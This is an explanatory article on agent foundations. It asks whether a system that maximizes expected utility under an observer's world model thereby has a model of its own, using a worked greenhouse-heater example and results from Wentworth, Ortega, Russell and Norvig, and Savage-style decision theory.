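# Does maximizing expected utility under a God's-eye world model imply maximizing it under the system's own?

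## What is being asked, and whose world model is meant?

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It describes a decision maker using probabilities for the ways the world might be and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the decision maker takes that action. Someone who always takes the action with the highest average maximizes expected utility.

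In the textbook case of expected utility theory, one person holds the probabilities, cares about the outcomes and makes the choice. But an observer can also apply the theory to a bacterium or a thermostat. She writes down her own probabilities for its surroundings, picks a utility function, and may find that its behavior maximizes expected utility given both. One question in agent foundations, the study of what an agent is and how to recognize one in a physical system, is whether it follows that the bacterium has its own picture of its surroundings and acts on it.

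### The best policy, seen from outside

Suppose the world is in some state $s$ that the system cannot see directly. The system receives an observation $o$, such as a sensor reading, which depends on the state but can be misleading, and then takes an action $a$. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every observation. If the system acts repeatedly, the rule takes the whole history so far as its input. A policy describes only the system's behavior, not the process that produces it.

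The observer holds a complete probabilistic model of the world, the system included. This is the outside model, or God's-eye model. From it she reads off the probability $P(s)$ of each state and the probability $P(o \mid s)$ of each observation in that state. With a utility function $u(s,a)$ added, every policy gets a score:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s} P(s) \sum_{o} P(o \mid s)\, u(s, \pi(o)).$$

An outside maximizer is a system whose policy has the highest score among the policies open to it. (Randomizing never helps here, because the score of a randomized policy is just an average of the scores of deterministic ones.)

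Grouping the terms by observation gives the same score in another form:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o) \sum_{s} P(s \mid o)\, u(s, \pi(o)).$$

$P(s \mid o)$ is the posterior, the probability of state $s$ given observation $o$. By Bayes' rule, it equals $P(s)P(o \mid s)/P(o)$. If the system is free to pair any action with any observation, the best policy responds to each observation with the action that has the highest expected utility under the posterior. Posteriors therefore appear in the observer's calculation of the best policy, but it is much less clear that they have to appear anywhere else, including inside the system.

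### The greenhouse switch

A greenhouse has a heater and a temperature sensor. Frost comes on a given night with probability 0.2. The sensor reads "cold" with probability 0.9 if there is frost and 0.2 if there is none. Running the heater costs 3 and prevents all damage; a frost with the heater off costs 10.

In 100 typical nights there are 20 frosts, and the sensor reads "cold" on 18 of them. It also reads "cold" on 16 of the 80 frost-free nights. That makes 34 "cold" readings, so the posterior probability of frost after one is 18/34, or about 0.53. Frost occurs on only 2 of the other 66 nights, so without a "cold" reading the probability is about 0.03. Heating costs 3 either way, and not heating has an expected cost of 10 times the probability of frost, so heating is better when that probability is above 0.3. The best policy is therefore to heat only when the sensor reads "cold". Without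 the sensor, the probability would stay at 0.2, and the best policy would be never to heat.

There are four deterministic policies to compare:

| Policy | Nights heated per 100 | Unheated frosts per 100 | Expected utility per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat only on "cold" | 34 | 2 | −1.22 |
| Never heat | 0 | 20 | −2 |
| Always heat | 100 | 0 | −3 |
| Heat only when the reading is not "cold" | 66 | 18 | −3.78 |

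An electrician can put the winning policy into effect with one wire from the sensor to the heater. When the sensor reads "cold", current flows and the heater comes on. The wire does no multiplication. The number 0.2 is nowhere in it, and neither is the price of a bed of frozen tomatoes. Yet the greenhouse switch is an outside maximizer by the definition above, and no device with the same sensor and heater, however clever, could score better than −1.22. (A perfect sensor would allow −0.6.)

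The switch maximizes expected utility under the observer's model. Does this imply that it also does so under a world model of its own? Hardly anyone would say yes for a wire, but "a world model of its own" can mean several things, and under one of those meanings the answer is yes even for the wire. Most systems that people care about are also much more complicated than a wire, and their tasks may leave less room for shortcuts like the wire.

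The system's own model, if it has one, will generally differ from the outside model. The outside model covers everything, including the system, and an agent that is part of its world has no room for a model that complete. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to formalizing such agents, notes that an agent of this kind must rely on models that fit inside the environment they describe. The internal model, meaning whatever inside the system carries information about the world, is therefore at best smaller and coarser than the outside model.

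Even a complete internal model could be wrong. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) distinguishes an agent's true expected utility, averaged under the probabilities that actually govern its interaction with the environment, from its subjective expected utility, averaged under its own predictions. The two are equal when the predictions match the environment's real probabilities. Ortega concludes that little can be said about how they compare otherwise. But his agents have predictions from the start, because a designer builds them by maximizing expected utility under those predictions. The switch raises a more basic doubt about whether there are any predictions at all.

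Ortega also writes in his thesis that a designer can first specify what an agent believes and then derive how it behaves, much as a programmer writes in a high-level language and compiles the result into machine code. The compiled program runs without its source text. In the greenhouse, the observer's probabilities and costs are the source text, and the wire is the compiled program.

### Three readings of "inside maximizer"

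An inside maximizer is a system that maximizes expected utility under its own world model. On the weakest reading, the *as-if reading*, this means that the system behaves as a maximizer with some probabilities and utilities would. The greenhouse switch and every other outside maximizer meet this condition, because the observer's own $P$ and $u$ can serve as those probabilities and utilities. The inference from outside to inside maximizer is therefore valid on this reading, but we learn nothing from it about the inside of the system.

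The as-if reading can have even less content. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* includes a short proof that any policy can be made optimal if rewards can be assigned freely at every step. An as-if claim therefore has content only once we specify what the utility depends on (in the greenhouse example, frost damage and fuel). Coherence theorems, which derive probabilities and utilities from the consistency of a system's choices, also make as-if claims.

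The *stored-model reading* is stricter. It requires the system's internal state to carry the probabilities that the evidence supports, which are 0.53 after "cold" and 0.03 otherwise. The switch's wire either carries current or does not. An observer who already has the outside model can translate "current" as 0.53 and "no current" as 0.03, and might therefore say that the wire carries the posterior. But if the switch is moved to a colder valley, where frost has probability 0.3, the posterior after "cold" rises to 0.66 while the current in the wire stays the same. The number therefore came from the observer's translation. A defender of the wire could reply that its state still preserves all the information the sensor provides about frost. That is true, and there is real disagreement about how much credit it deserves. A memory chip that held 0.53 in one valley and 0.66 in the other would satisfy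 the stored-model reading much more plainly, even if the chip were not connected to the heater.

On the *used-model reading*, the system must arrive at its choices by evaluating actions with its internal model and its own utility function. A small computer in place of the wire would do this. Its memory would hold the three probabilities and the two costs. When a reading came in, it would apply Bayes' rule, multiply the posterior by 10, compare the result with 3 and switch the heater accordingly. It would do the same thing as the wire every night, so someone who watched only the sensor and the heater could never tell which was installed. The two differ in how they work inside, and a theorem about behaviour alone cannot distinguish them.

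John Wentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) expresses the difference in notation, writing an agent as $(A \to B) \to A$. The inner arrow is a model, a function from actions to the outcomes they would bring about. The agent takes that model as input and outputs an action. The greenhouse switch is only $O \to A$, a function from observations to actions that takes no model as input.

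It is harder to say what this means for a physical object. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, proposes that a world model and a search process should each be a subsystem that is largely isolated from the rest and interacts with it through a narrow interface. The world model takes in observations and answers queries. The search process takes in any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan. He adds that search need not involve listing every action and checking its consequences. The greenhouse computer is a doubtful case by his standard, because it solves only one problem. It would come closer if the owner could type in new costs or a crop with a different frost tolerance. The used-model reading accepts a narrower range of goals than Wentworth does, but it requires the system to evaluate options by their expected utility.

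A system that passes on the used-model reading may still have a different utility from the one the observer had in mind. Doubling both costs in the greenhouse computer would make no difference, because the theory fixes utilities only up to the choice of a scale and a zero point. But if the installer entered the cost of heating as 1 instead of 3, the computer would heat whenever the probability of frost exceeded 0.1. Since the posteriors are 0.53 and 0.03, it would still heat only on "cold", and it would still be an outside maximizer by the observer's costs, but internally it would be maximizing a different utility. If the sensor broke and the computer had to rely on the prior probability of 0.2, it would run the heater every night, whereas with the right costs it would leave the heater off.

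### Why the question arose

The question comes partly from biology. In an interview with Daniel Filan on episode 15 of the AXRP podcast, Wentworth recalls that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information about its surroundings, keeping an internal model of them, and using that model to decide what to do. But the mathematical models biologists work with are simple dynamical systems with some feedback loops. Wentworth found no method for getting from those equations to the goals and world models that biologists describe.

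His example is chemotaxis, the way the bacterium finds food. When a sugar cube is dropped into a tray of water, the concentration of sugar falls with distance from the cube. At the scale of a single cell, any one measurement of that gradient is very noisy, so the cell has to track the concentration over time. A chemical signal at its surface is high while the concentration is rising, low while it is falling, and drifts back to a baseline when it holds steady. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to the sugar quite quickly. Unlike the greenhouse wire, the cell keeps a trace of the recent past. It is an open question whether this trace amounts to a model of the surroundings or only makes the cell a slightly better switch.

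In the comments under *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth asks, "what's the world model and utility function of an e-coli?" He notes that some answers would make the description of the bacterium as an expected utility maximizer trivial. He wants a sense in which the bacterium approximates one and a rock does not, and at the time he looked to the coherence theorems to provide it.

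He found a second puzzle in financial markets. An ideal market as a whole need not be an expected utility maximizer, even though nobody can reliably extract money from it and the usual coherence arguments would therefore imply that it is one. The exchange rate that a market will accept between two stocks can depend on the order of earlier trades, because those trades determine which traders end up rich. No single utility function over the market's holdings can reproduce that dependence. So even the as-if description, which fits the wire trivially, can fail when the utility function must be defined over something specific, such as the market's holdings.

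Such cases led to a research programme. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) defines a selection theorem as a result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour across some broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or competition for profit. An agent's "kind" covers its main components, how they pass information to one another, and how this abstract picture relates to the underlying physical system. The theorem need not mention selection, and may simply state a property that all the best policies share. His list of open questions includes whether the agent has a world model and whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

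The programme needs an answer to the greenhouse question because selection keeps whatever does well in the actual environment, regardless of mechanism, so enough selection should produce something close to a maximizer as judged from outside. Wentworth expects that large evolved systems in sufficiently complex environments will turn out to have the matching structure inside. He reasons that a choice settled in advance by selection, like the one the electrician made, has to serve in every environment the system might meet, whereas a choice made on the spot can draw on data about the current one. Waiting gains nothing when there are only two possible readings and one heater, but it may gain a great deal when the stream of data is richer. He offers this as an argument for expecting a theorem.

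In a comment under Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), Thomas Kwa offered 5,000 dollars for the missing result that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, it very likely has an internal world model and a search process. When Wentworth later set out what would count as a solution, he required the steering to be robust and ruled out any proof that two systems merely behave alike. This disqualified the coherence theorems and the Good Regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics that people often cite as proof that successful control requires a model. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* tries to repair the latter.

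## Can a system fit one description and fail the other?

The greenhouse wire is an outside maximizer, but it evaluates nothing, so it is not an inside maximizer on the used-model reading. The same can happen with any task, however complicated, as long as something else works out the answers beforehand. Conversely, a system can calculate expected utilities flawlessly and still follow a bad policy because its probabilities are wrong.

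### Lookup tables and reflexes

In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish an agent's function, its policy written out as a table, from its program, which runs inside the agent and produces the actions.

Suppose an engineer who has the outside model works out the best action for every history and stores the results in a device as a table. The device looks up the current history and performs the action listed there. Its policy is the best one available, so it is an outside maximizer. But it doesn't use probabilities or compare actions, so it is not an inside maximizer.

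The maximizing happened before anyone switched the device on, which is when standard decision theory says all of it happens. Ortega points out that in the usual formulation the policy is chosen before the first observation, so an agent has to "know how it will act under all potential situations" in advance. The Bellman equations, the usual method of solution, start from complete histories and work backwards, averaging over the next observation and picking the best next action at each step. The result is one action per history, which is all the device stores.

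Selection can produce the same list without anyone calculating expected utility. Suppose a nursery chain wires the heaters in a thousand greenhouses at random, so that each follows one of the four policies. After every winter, it rewires the greenhouses with the highest losses to match those with the lowest. Heating only on "cold" loses the least, so after enough winters nearly every greenhouse is wired that way. Neither the managers nor the heaters ever have a figure for the probability of frost. The actual frequency of frost affects the wiring through the losses recorded each winter.

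Russell and Norvig's first example of a rational agent is a reflex of this kind. A robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares sucks up the dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. It earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. Under these conditions, they claim, no other agent has a higher expected score. But if the cleaner loses a point for each move, the same rule does badly, because the cleaner keeps moving between two clean squares. They describe a similar failure in the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle still makes the motions of plugging the nest.

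The cleaner arguably knows the layout of its world, and Russell and Norvig count built-in knowledge as the agent's own when they define rationality. But they add that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own observations. On the used-model reading, the layout does not count as the cleaner's model, because the cleaner does not consult it when choosing an action.

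The trouble with tables is their size. If a device can receive any of $m$ observations at each step and runs for $T$ steps, a full table needs a row for every history of every length:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} m^t.$$

For a greenhouse sensor with two readings, the table has more than two billion rows after 30 nights. Alex's Notes, an online summary of the same textbook, gives $10^{150}$ entries for a chess table, compared with fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms in the known universe. Nobody will build the chess table, so a machine that plays chess well must choose its moves some other way.

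*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* derives a bound from this idea. Suppose an experimenter tests a black box on $N$ inputs and it gives the right output every time. If the box contains a lookup table, the table must hold a code for each of the $N$ inputs and $N$ outputs. Frequent entries can have shorter codes, but if all the entries are different, even the most efficient coding needs $2N\log_2(2N)$ bits, or about 22,000 bits for a thousand tests. A program that computes the function has a fixed length, however many inputs the experimenter tests. If the box passes more tests than a table of its size could cover, it does not contain a table.

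Given a limit on size, this is a real inference from behaviour to structure, but a weak one, as the post acknowledges. The post gives the example of a function that appends a thousand zeros to any string it receives. A short program for this is not a lookup table, but it doesn't evaluate options either. Many programs also fall between the two. One commenter describes a program that reduces its input with a little arithmetic, then looks up the remainder.

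The growth in the number of histories also matters only if the best policy treats many of them differently. If frosts on different nights are independent, last week's readings are irrelevant to tonight, and the two-row table that the wire implements is enough for any number of nights. If frosts come in spells, earlier readings matter, but a short rule such as "heat if at least two of the last three readings were cold" might still do nearly as well as the full table. So a limit on size rules out the full table but still allows many other systems that are not inside maximizers.

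### Maximizing utility by shortening a description

Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* also illustrates how little the outside description involves the system. It shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a particular code.

A code assigns a string of bits to every outcome. To keep the average message short, common outcomes should get short strings, much as Morse code uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a probabilistic model $M$ gives outcome $x$ the probability $P[x \mid M]$, the best code for $M$ spends $-\log_2 P[x \mid M]$ bits on it. (These lengths need not be whole numbers, because an encoder can pack many outcomes together.)

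Wentworth uses two models. $M_1(\theta)$ gives the actual distribution of outcomes $X$, which depends on some adjustable feature $\theta$ of the world. In the greenhouse, $\theta$ is the wiring. $M_2$ is the model for which the code is best, and it stays fixed. The average length of a description is then

$$E\big[-\log_2 P[X \mid M_2] \,\big|\, M_1(\theta)\big].$$

Optimizing, in his sense, means changing $\theta$ so that this average falls. If we define utility as $u(X) = \log_2 P[X \mid M_2]$, a shorter average description is the same as a higher expected utility.

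He then goes the other way and constructs an $M_2$ from any given utility function. Exponentials are always positive, so $e^{\alpha u(X)}$ can serve as an unnormalized probability for any $\alpha > 0$. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$P[X \mid M_2] = e^{\beta} e^{\alpha u(X)}, \qquad \beta = -\ln \sum_X e^{\alpha u(X)}.$$

Taking logarithms shows that the description length of an outcome is a constant minus a positive multiple of its utility. The constant is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest expected utility has the shortest average description.

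The greenhouse has three outcomes to encode: a quiet night with no frost and no heating (utility 0), a heated night (−3) and an unheated frost (−10). With $\alpha = \ln 2$, the exponentials are powers of 2 (1, 1/8 and 1/1024). Dividing each by their sum, about 1.126, gives the outcomes' probabilities under $M_2$, which are about 0.888, 0.111 and 0.001. Encoding the outcomes takes 0.17, 3.17 and 10.17 bits. Over 100 nights, the wire produces 64 quiet nights, 34 heated nights and 2 unheated frosts, for an average of 1.39 bits per night. Never heating averages 2.17 bits per night.

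The average length splits into two parts:

$$E\big[-\log_2 P[X \mid M_2] \,\big|\, M_1\big] = H(X \mid M_1) + D_{KL}(M_1 \,\|\, M_2).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the outcomes, which is the average length that the best code for $M_1$ itself would achieve. It is higher the less predictable the outcomes are. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra bits spent because the code suits $M_2$ while the outcomes follow $M_1$. (Wentworth's post has the two models in the opposite order in this term. Leon Lang noted in a review of the post that the order looked wrong, and the algebra bears him out.) The four policies compare as follows:

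| Policy | Average bits | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat only on "cold" | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| Never heat | 2.17 | 0.72 | 1.45 |
| Always heat | 3.17 | 0 | 3.17 |
| Heat only when the reading is not "cold" | 3.95 | 1.26 | 2.69 |

Always heating makes the outcome perfectly predictable but still does badly, because $M_2$ puts most of its weight on quiet nights. The best policy makes the outcome somewhat less predictable but matches $M_2$ much more closely.

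Wentworth also shows how to hold the entropy fixed by adding variables to $X$. In the greenhouse, we could include the weather and the sensor reading. Neither depends on the wiring, and for any given wiring they determine the outcome, so all four policies would have the same entropy. If $M_2$ treats every combination of the added variables as equally likely, the policies still rank as before. Maximizing expected utility then means bringing the distribution of outcomes as close as possible to $M_2$. (The construction needs a finite world, or at least a finite sum in $\beta$. If utility is the number of paperclips and that number has no limit, the sum diverges, and Wentworth compares description lengths relative to a reference point instead.)

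Both models in the greenhouse example are ours, so we shouldn't read $M_1$ as the system's beliefs and $M_2$ as its goal, or conclude that every maximizer has a world model. We calculated $M_1$ from the true frequency of frost and $M_2$ from the price of heating and frost damage. $M_2$ also isn't unique, since every positive $\alpha$ gives a different one. Using powers of 4 instead of 2 would raise the probability of a quiet night from 0.888 to about 0.985 without changing the ranking of policies. When Jeffrey Ladish asked in the comments what the result implied about an intelligent system's model of the world, Wentworth replied that neither model belongs to the optimizer. $M_1$ is an observer's model, or the "God's-eye view", and there need not be an optimizer at all.

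Almost the same formula appears in neuroscientist Karl Friston's active inference framework, a theory about a system's own beliefs. It describes agents as choosing policies that minimize expected free energy. The commenter mattmacdermott explains that one of the two terms in expected free energy is Wentworth's average description length, with the agent's beliefs in place of $M_1$ and its preferences in place of $M_2$. So the mathematics works whether the first model belongs to the agent or to an observer. Friston's version assumes that the agent has beliefs, but we would need to establish that the greenhouse has them.

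In his reply to Ladish, Wentworth suggests how a system's own model might come back in. If a subsystem sets $\theta$, he argues, there is probably a limit to how short it can make the average description unless its choice of $\theta$ depends on other things in the environment, and to get past that limit it needs "knowledge" and a "model" of its own. In the greenhouse, the limit is 2.17 bits, the score of the best policy that ignores the sensor. To get below it, the heater must respond to something correlated with frost. The wire does this by responding to the sensor and reaches 1.39 bits, but it evaluates nothing. Getting past the limit therefore requires a system to depend on its environment, but not to have a model in the used-model sense.

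### Sound calculation with a false prior

Now put the small computer back in place of the wire, and let the installer enter 0.05 instead of 0.2 as the prior probability of frost. The sensor's error rates and the costs are correct, and the computer makes no mistakes in its arithmetic. When the sensor reads "cold", Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.19.$$

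Heating raises expected utility only when the probability is above 0.3, so the heater stays off. After the other reading the probability is below 0.01, so the heater stays off then too, and the computer never heats. Under its own prior this is the best policy, with an expected utility of −0.5 a night against about −0.76 for heating only on "cold". Under the outside model its expected utility is −2 a night, 0.78 lower than the plain wire's. The computer is therefore an inside maximizer on the used-model reading but not an outside maximizer.

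Ortega's distinction between subjective and true expected utility covers the general case. Write $\hat{P}$ for the agent's predictions and $P$ for the probabilities with which the environment actually produces observations. He defines an agent as knowing its environment if

$$\hat{P}(o_t \mid h, a_t) = P(o_t \mid h, a_t)$$

for every history $h$, action $a_t$ and next observation $o_t$. Without that knowledge, an agent that maximizes subjective expected utility is sure to be optimal only with respect to its own predictions.

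An error in the prior can make the computer's estimate of its expected utility too high or too low. With a prior of 0.05, its estimate is −0.5 and the true value is −2. With a prior of 0.5, it heats only on "cold", and its estimate is −2.15 while the true value is −1.22. In the second case it greatly overestimates the frequency of frost but still maximizes expected utility under the God's-eye model.

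The greenhouse computer's policy is worse on average, over any number of winters, so its poor results can't be put down to bad luck. Russell and Norvig illustrate bad luck with a man who sees a friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, steps into the road and is crushed by a cargo door that falls from a passing airliner. His choice may have been the best one under a perfectly accurate model.

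A system that maximizes expected utility under its own model can learn to correct that model, but it doesn't have to. Ortega compares two ways of predicting a coin of unknown bias. One always gives heads a probability of 1/2. The other gives it $(h+1)/(t+2)$ after $h$ heads in $t$ tosses, which converges on the coin's true rate. A greenhouse computer could learn in a similar way if it treated the frequency of frost as unknown. A prior of 0.05 for frost implies a "cold" reading on about 24 nights in 100, and the sensor gives one on 34. But a computer that treats 0.05 as settled will never revise it, and it still maximizes expected utility under that number. Even a computer that learns would typically lose some utility before its estimate had moved far enough.

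Cutting the wire gives a fourth device, which also never heats:

| Device | Evaluates actions with its own model? | Policy | Expected utility per night under the outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | No | Heat only on "cold" | −1.22 |
| Computer with prior 0.2 | Yes | Heat only on "cold" | −1.22 |
| Computer with prior 0.05 | Yes | Never heat | −2 |
| Cut wire | No | Never heat | −2 |

### Searching the world and searching a map of it

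All the outside maximizers so far got their policies by searching among options, but the searches happened in different places. The nursery chain tried out wirings on real greenhouses, while the computer with the correct prior compares heating with not heating in its own memory. Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) treats this as a basic division among optimizers. A route planner searches over routes in a model of the roads, whereas a thermostat, a heat-seeking missile and water flowing downhill work directly on the world. Both kinds steer part of the world into a smaller set of states, which Wentworth calls equivalent to maximizing expected utility in a God's-eye model, so the outside description doesn't distinguish them.

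In his example, someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. She can take each rock in turn to a balance scale, throw it away if it is heavier than the reference, and otherwise keep it if it is heavier than the best rock so far. Or she can weigh every rock once, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and run the same comparisons there. The algorithm is identical, but with the spreadsheet she must then find the right rock in the pile.

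The spreadsheet can go wrong in more ways than the balance, which is all she has to trust if she uses it. The scale may drift out of calibration, the masses may not be precise enough, and a row may be matched to the wrong rock. Wentworth notes that, for similar reasons, many feedback controllers work well even when their designer's model of the system is not quite right. He adds that an optimal controller can minimize expected cost under some model without representing that model.

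A map is worth making when it can be used for many tasks, including ones nobody had in mind when making it. The same spreadsheet can be used to find the lightest rock, or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Wentworth calls the map a capital investment. Sorting 1,000 rocks by weight takes roughly 10,000 comparisons on the balance, but each new reference weight then needs only about 10, compared with at least 1,000 without the sorting. After ten or so reference weights, sorting takes fewer comparisons in total.

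Several commenters doubted that the distinction is sharp. One argued that the same information is present in both cases and only its location differs, since a spreadsheet is as much a part of the physical world as a pile of rocks. Another thought it was a difference of degree. Sorting supports them, because a row of rocks arranged by weight does much of what the spreadsheet does, and it is hard to say whether the row is a map or just sorted rocks. Wentworth ends by asking how to recognize a map embedded in the territory, or a search running on such a map.

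Despite these doubts, the computer and the wire differ in practice when the task changes. Suppose the greenhouse owner switches to a hardier crop that loses only 5 in a frost. Heating is now worthwhile only when the probability of frost is above 0.6, and even a "cold" reading raises it only to 0.53. A computer with the correct prior only needs the owner to enter the new loss. It then leaves the heater off, for an expected utility of −1 a night. The wire keeps turning the heater on whenever the sensor reads "cold", for an expected utility of −1.12, until someone has it rewired.

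## Can behaviour show which probabilities and utilities are the system's own?

Suppose someone seals the greenhouse controller in a box, so that an observer sees only the sensor readings and whether the heater comes on. She can try to work backwards to probabilities and utilities under which the box's choices maximize expected utility. Decision theorists have tried this with people since Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed, between the world wars, measuring belief by willingness to bet. Several theorems give conditions under which the attempt succeeds, and whenever it does, the box is an inside maximizer on the as-if reading. But the theorems are much weaker evidence that these probabilities and utilities belong to the box and not just to the observer.

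### Where the probabilities come from

The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. It makes four assumptions about a person's preferences. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z (transitivity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which she prefers (independence). No lottery is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). Preferences that meet all four assumptions always match a ranking by expected utility, and the utility function is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

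The theorem takes the probabilities as an input. Wentworth objects that they must then come from somewhere else, so they need not be the agent's. If our observer describes an unheated night after a "cold" reading as a lottery with a 0.53 chance of losing 10, she supplied the 0.53 herself, and the theorem gives her no reason to attribute it to the box.

Leonard Savage's theorem derives probabilities and a utility function from preferences among acts, without assuming any probabilities. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Two examples are "lose 3 whatever the weather" and "lose 10 if there is frost and nothing otherwise". If the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they match expected utility under the derived probabilities and utility function.

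Abraham Wald's complete class theorem also produces probabilities, and it applies directly to the greenhouse. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. With finitely many states, observations and actions, and with randomized policies included, the undominated policies are exactly those that have the highest expected utility for some prior with no zeros in it. With the usual costs of 3 for heating and 10 for an unheated frost, the four greenhouse policies compare as follows:

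| Policy | Expected loss if there is frost | Expected loss if there is none | Best if the prior probability of frost is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat only on "cold" | 3.7 | 0.6 | between 0.087 and 0.774 |
| Never heat | 10 | 0 | below 0.087 |
| Always heat | 3 | 3 | above 0.774 |
| Heat only when the reading is not "cold" | 9.3 | 2.4 | (no such prior) |

The last policy is worse than the first in both columns, so it is worse under every prior. Let $p$ be the prior probability of frost. Heating only on "cold" loses $3.7p + 0.6(1-p)$ on average. Never heating loses $10p$, which equals this when $p = 0.6/6.9 \approx 0.087$. Always heating loses 3, which equals it when $p = 2.4/3.1 \approx 0.774$. Between these two values of $p$, heating only on "cold", as the greenhouse switch does, is the best policy. An observer who knows the losses therefore learns only that the switch's prior, if it has one,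 lies in that range, however long they watch it.

She could narrow the range by varying the price of heating from night to night and giving the box a second input for the price. After a "cold" reading, a computer with a prior of 0.2 will heat at any price below about 5.29, which is 10 times its posterior. The price at which it stops heating reveals the posterior, and the sensor's error rates then give the prior. A wire's output wouldn't depend on the price, and no single prior fits that behaviour. A maximizer needs a prior of at least 0.67 to heat after "cold" at a price of 9, but at most 0.47 to leave the heater off after the other reading at a price of 1. So even an as-if description holds only for a given range of choices, and the wire's description holds because the wire has so few choices.

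Wentworth compares this way of obtaining probabilities with reading them off the prices of stock options. When an option to buy a share at 99 dollars expires, it is worth the amount by which the share price exceeds 99 dollars, or nothing if the price is lower. Suppose share prices come in whole dollars. Someone who buys one option at 99 and one at 101, and sells two at 100, gets one dollar if the share ends at exactly 100 and nothing otherwise. If this package costs 4 cents, then, ignoring interest, the market's implied probability that the share ends at 100 is 0.04. Wentworth explains that many coherence theorems derive probabilities in much the same way from the trade-offs an agent accepts.

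But the comparison also shows how this can go wrong. Suppose all investors put the probability of a crash at 2 percent, but a dollar is worth twice as much to them in a crash as at other times. A contract that pays a dollar in a crash will then sell for about 4 cents. The price combines how likely investors think a crash is with how much they would value the money in one, so we can't work out either from the price alone.

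### Trading beliefs against values

The same problem affects every system that maximizes expected utility. Take the observer's prior $P$ and utility $u$, and let $P'$ be any other prior that gives every state a positive probability. Now define a new utility function by

$$u'(s,a) = \frac{P(s)}{P'(s)}\,u(s,a).$$

The score of any policy under the new pair is

$$V'(\pi) = \sum_s P'(s) \sum_o P(o \mid s)\, \frac{P(s)}{P'(s)}\, u(s,\pi(o)) = V(\pi),$$

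because $P'(s)$ cancels. Every policy keeps exactly the score it had. The new pair therefore explains every choice that the old pair explained, and no choice between policies can count in favour of one over the other. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the same argument for Savage's acts. He concludes that, among priors that give every state a positive probability, choices leave the decision maker's beliefs "fully unidentified".

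In the greenhouse, suppose we want the switch to have a prior of 0.5. We multiply the costs on frosty nights by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the costs on other nights by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6:

| | Original pair | Reweighted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of frost | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of heating on a frosty night | 3 | 1.2 |
| Cost of heating on a frost-free night | 3 | 4.8 |
| Cost of an unheated frost | 10 | 4 |

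After a "cold" reading, the posterior under the new prior is about 0.82. Heating then has an expected cost of about 1.85, and not heating about 3.27, so the heater should come on. After the other reading, the posterior is about 0.11, and the expected costs are 4.4 for heating and 0.44 for not heating, so it should stay off. The policy's score is still −1.22 a night. Varying the price of heating no longer helps us tell the two pairs of probabilities and utilities apart, since the price at which a maximizer stops heating after "cold" is about 5.29 under both. Letting the system learn the frequency of frost from experience doesn't help either, because we can treat the unknown frequency as part of the state and reweight over that too.

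The fuel bill is 3 on every night, but the observer can't reject the second pair on that basis, because how much the bill matters to the system could depend on the weather. Perhaps running the heater on a mild night scorches the seedlings. Decision theorists call a utility function state-dependent if the value of an outcome varies with the state in which it occurs. Savage's theorem yields a unique prior only if we assume that utility is not state-dependent. Edi Karni, in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, points out that the axioms do not imply this assumption, and that it has no behavioural content. He concludes that even if a person has probabilistic beliefs and obeys every axiom, nobody can test whether the probabilities in Savage's model are her beliefs.

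Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used currencies to illustrate the problem, and Baccelli explains their example. Suppose a trader is indifferent between a dollar if one party wins an election and a dollar if the other party does. An observer who measures value in dollars will conclude that she gives each party an even chance. Now suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if the first party wins and two dollars if the second does. The trader is then also indifferent between one euro if the first party wins and half a euro if the second does. An observer who measures value in euros will conclude that she gives the parties chances of one third and two thirds. Her bets are the same in either case, so the probabilities attributed to her depend on which currency the observer uses to measure value.

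Some theorists instead measure a person's probabilities by comparing her bets with bets on a roulette wheel, whose chances are known. If she is indifferent between getting a prize if there is frost and getting the same prize with a known chance of 0.6, her probability of frost is supposedly 0.6. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann built a theorem on such comparisons. But the method works only if the prize is worth the same to her with or without frost. If the prize is a sack of coal, she may want it more in a frost, and then 0.6 overstates her probability.

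### Is there any way to separate them?

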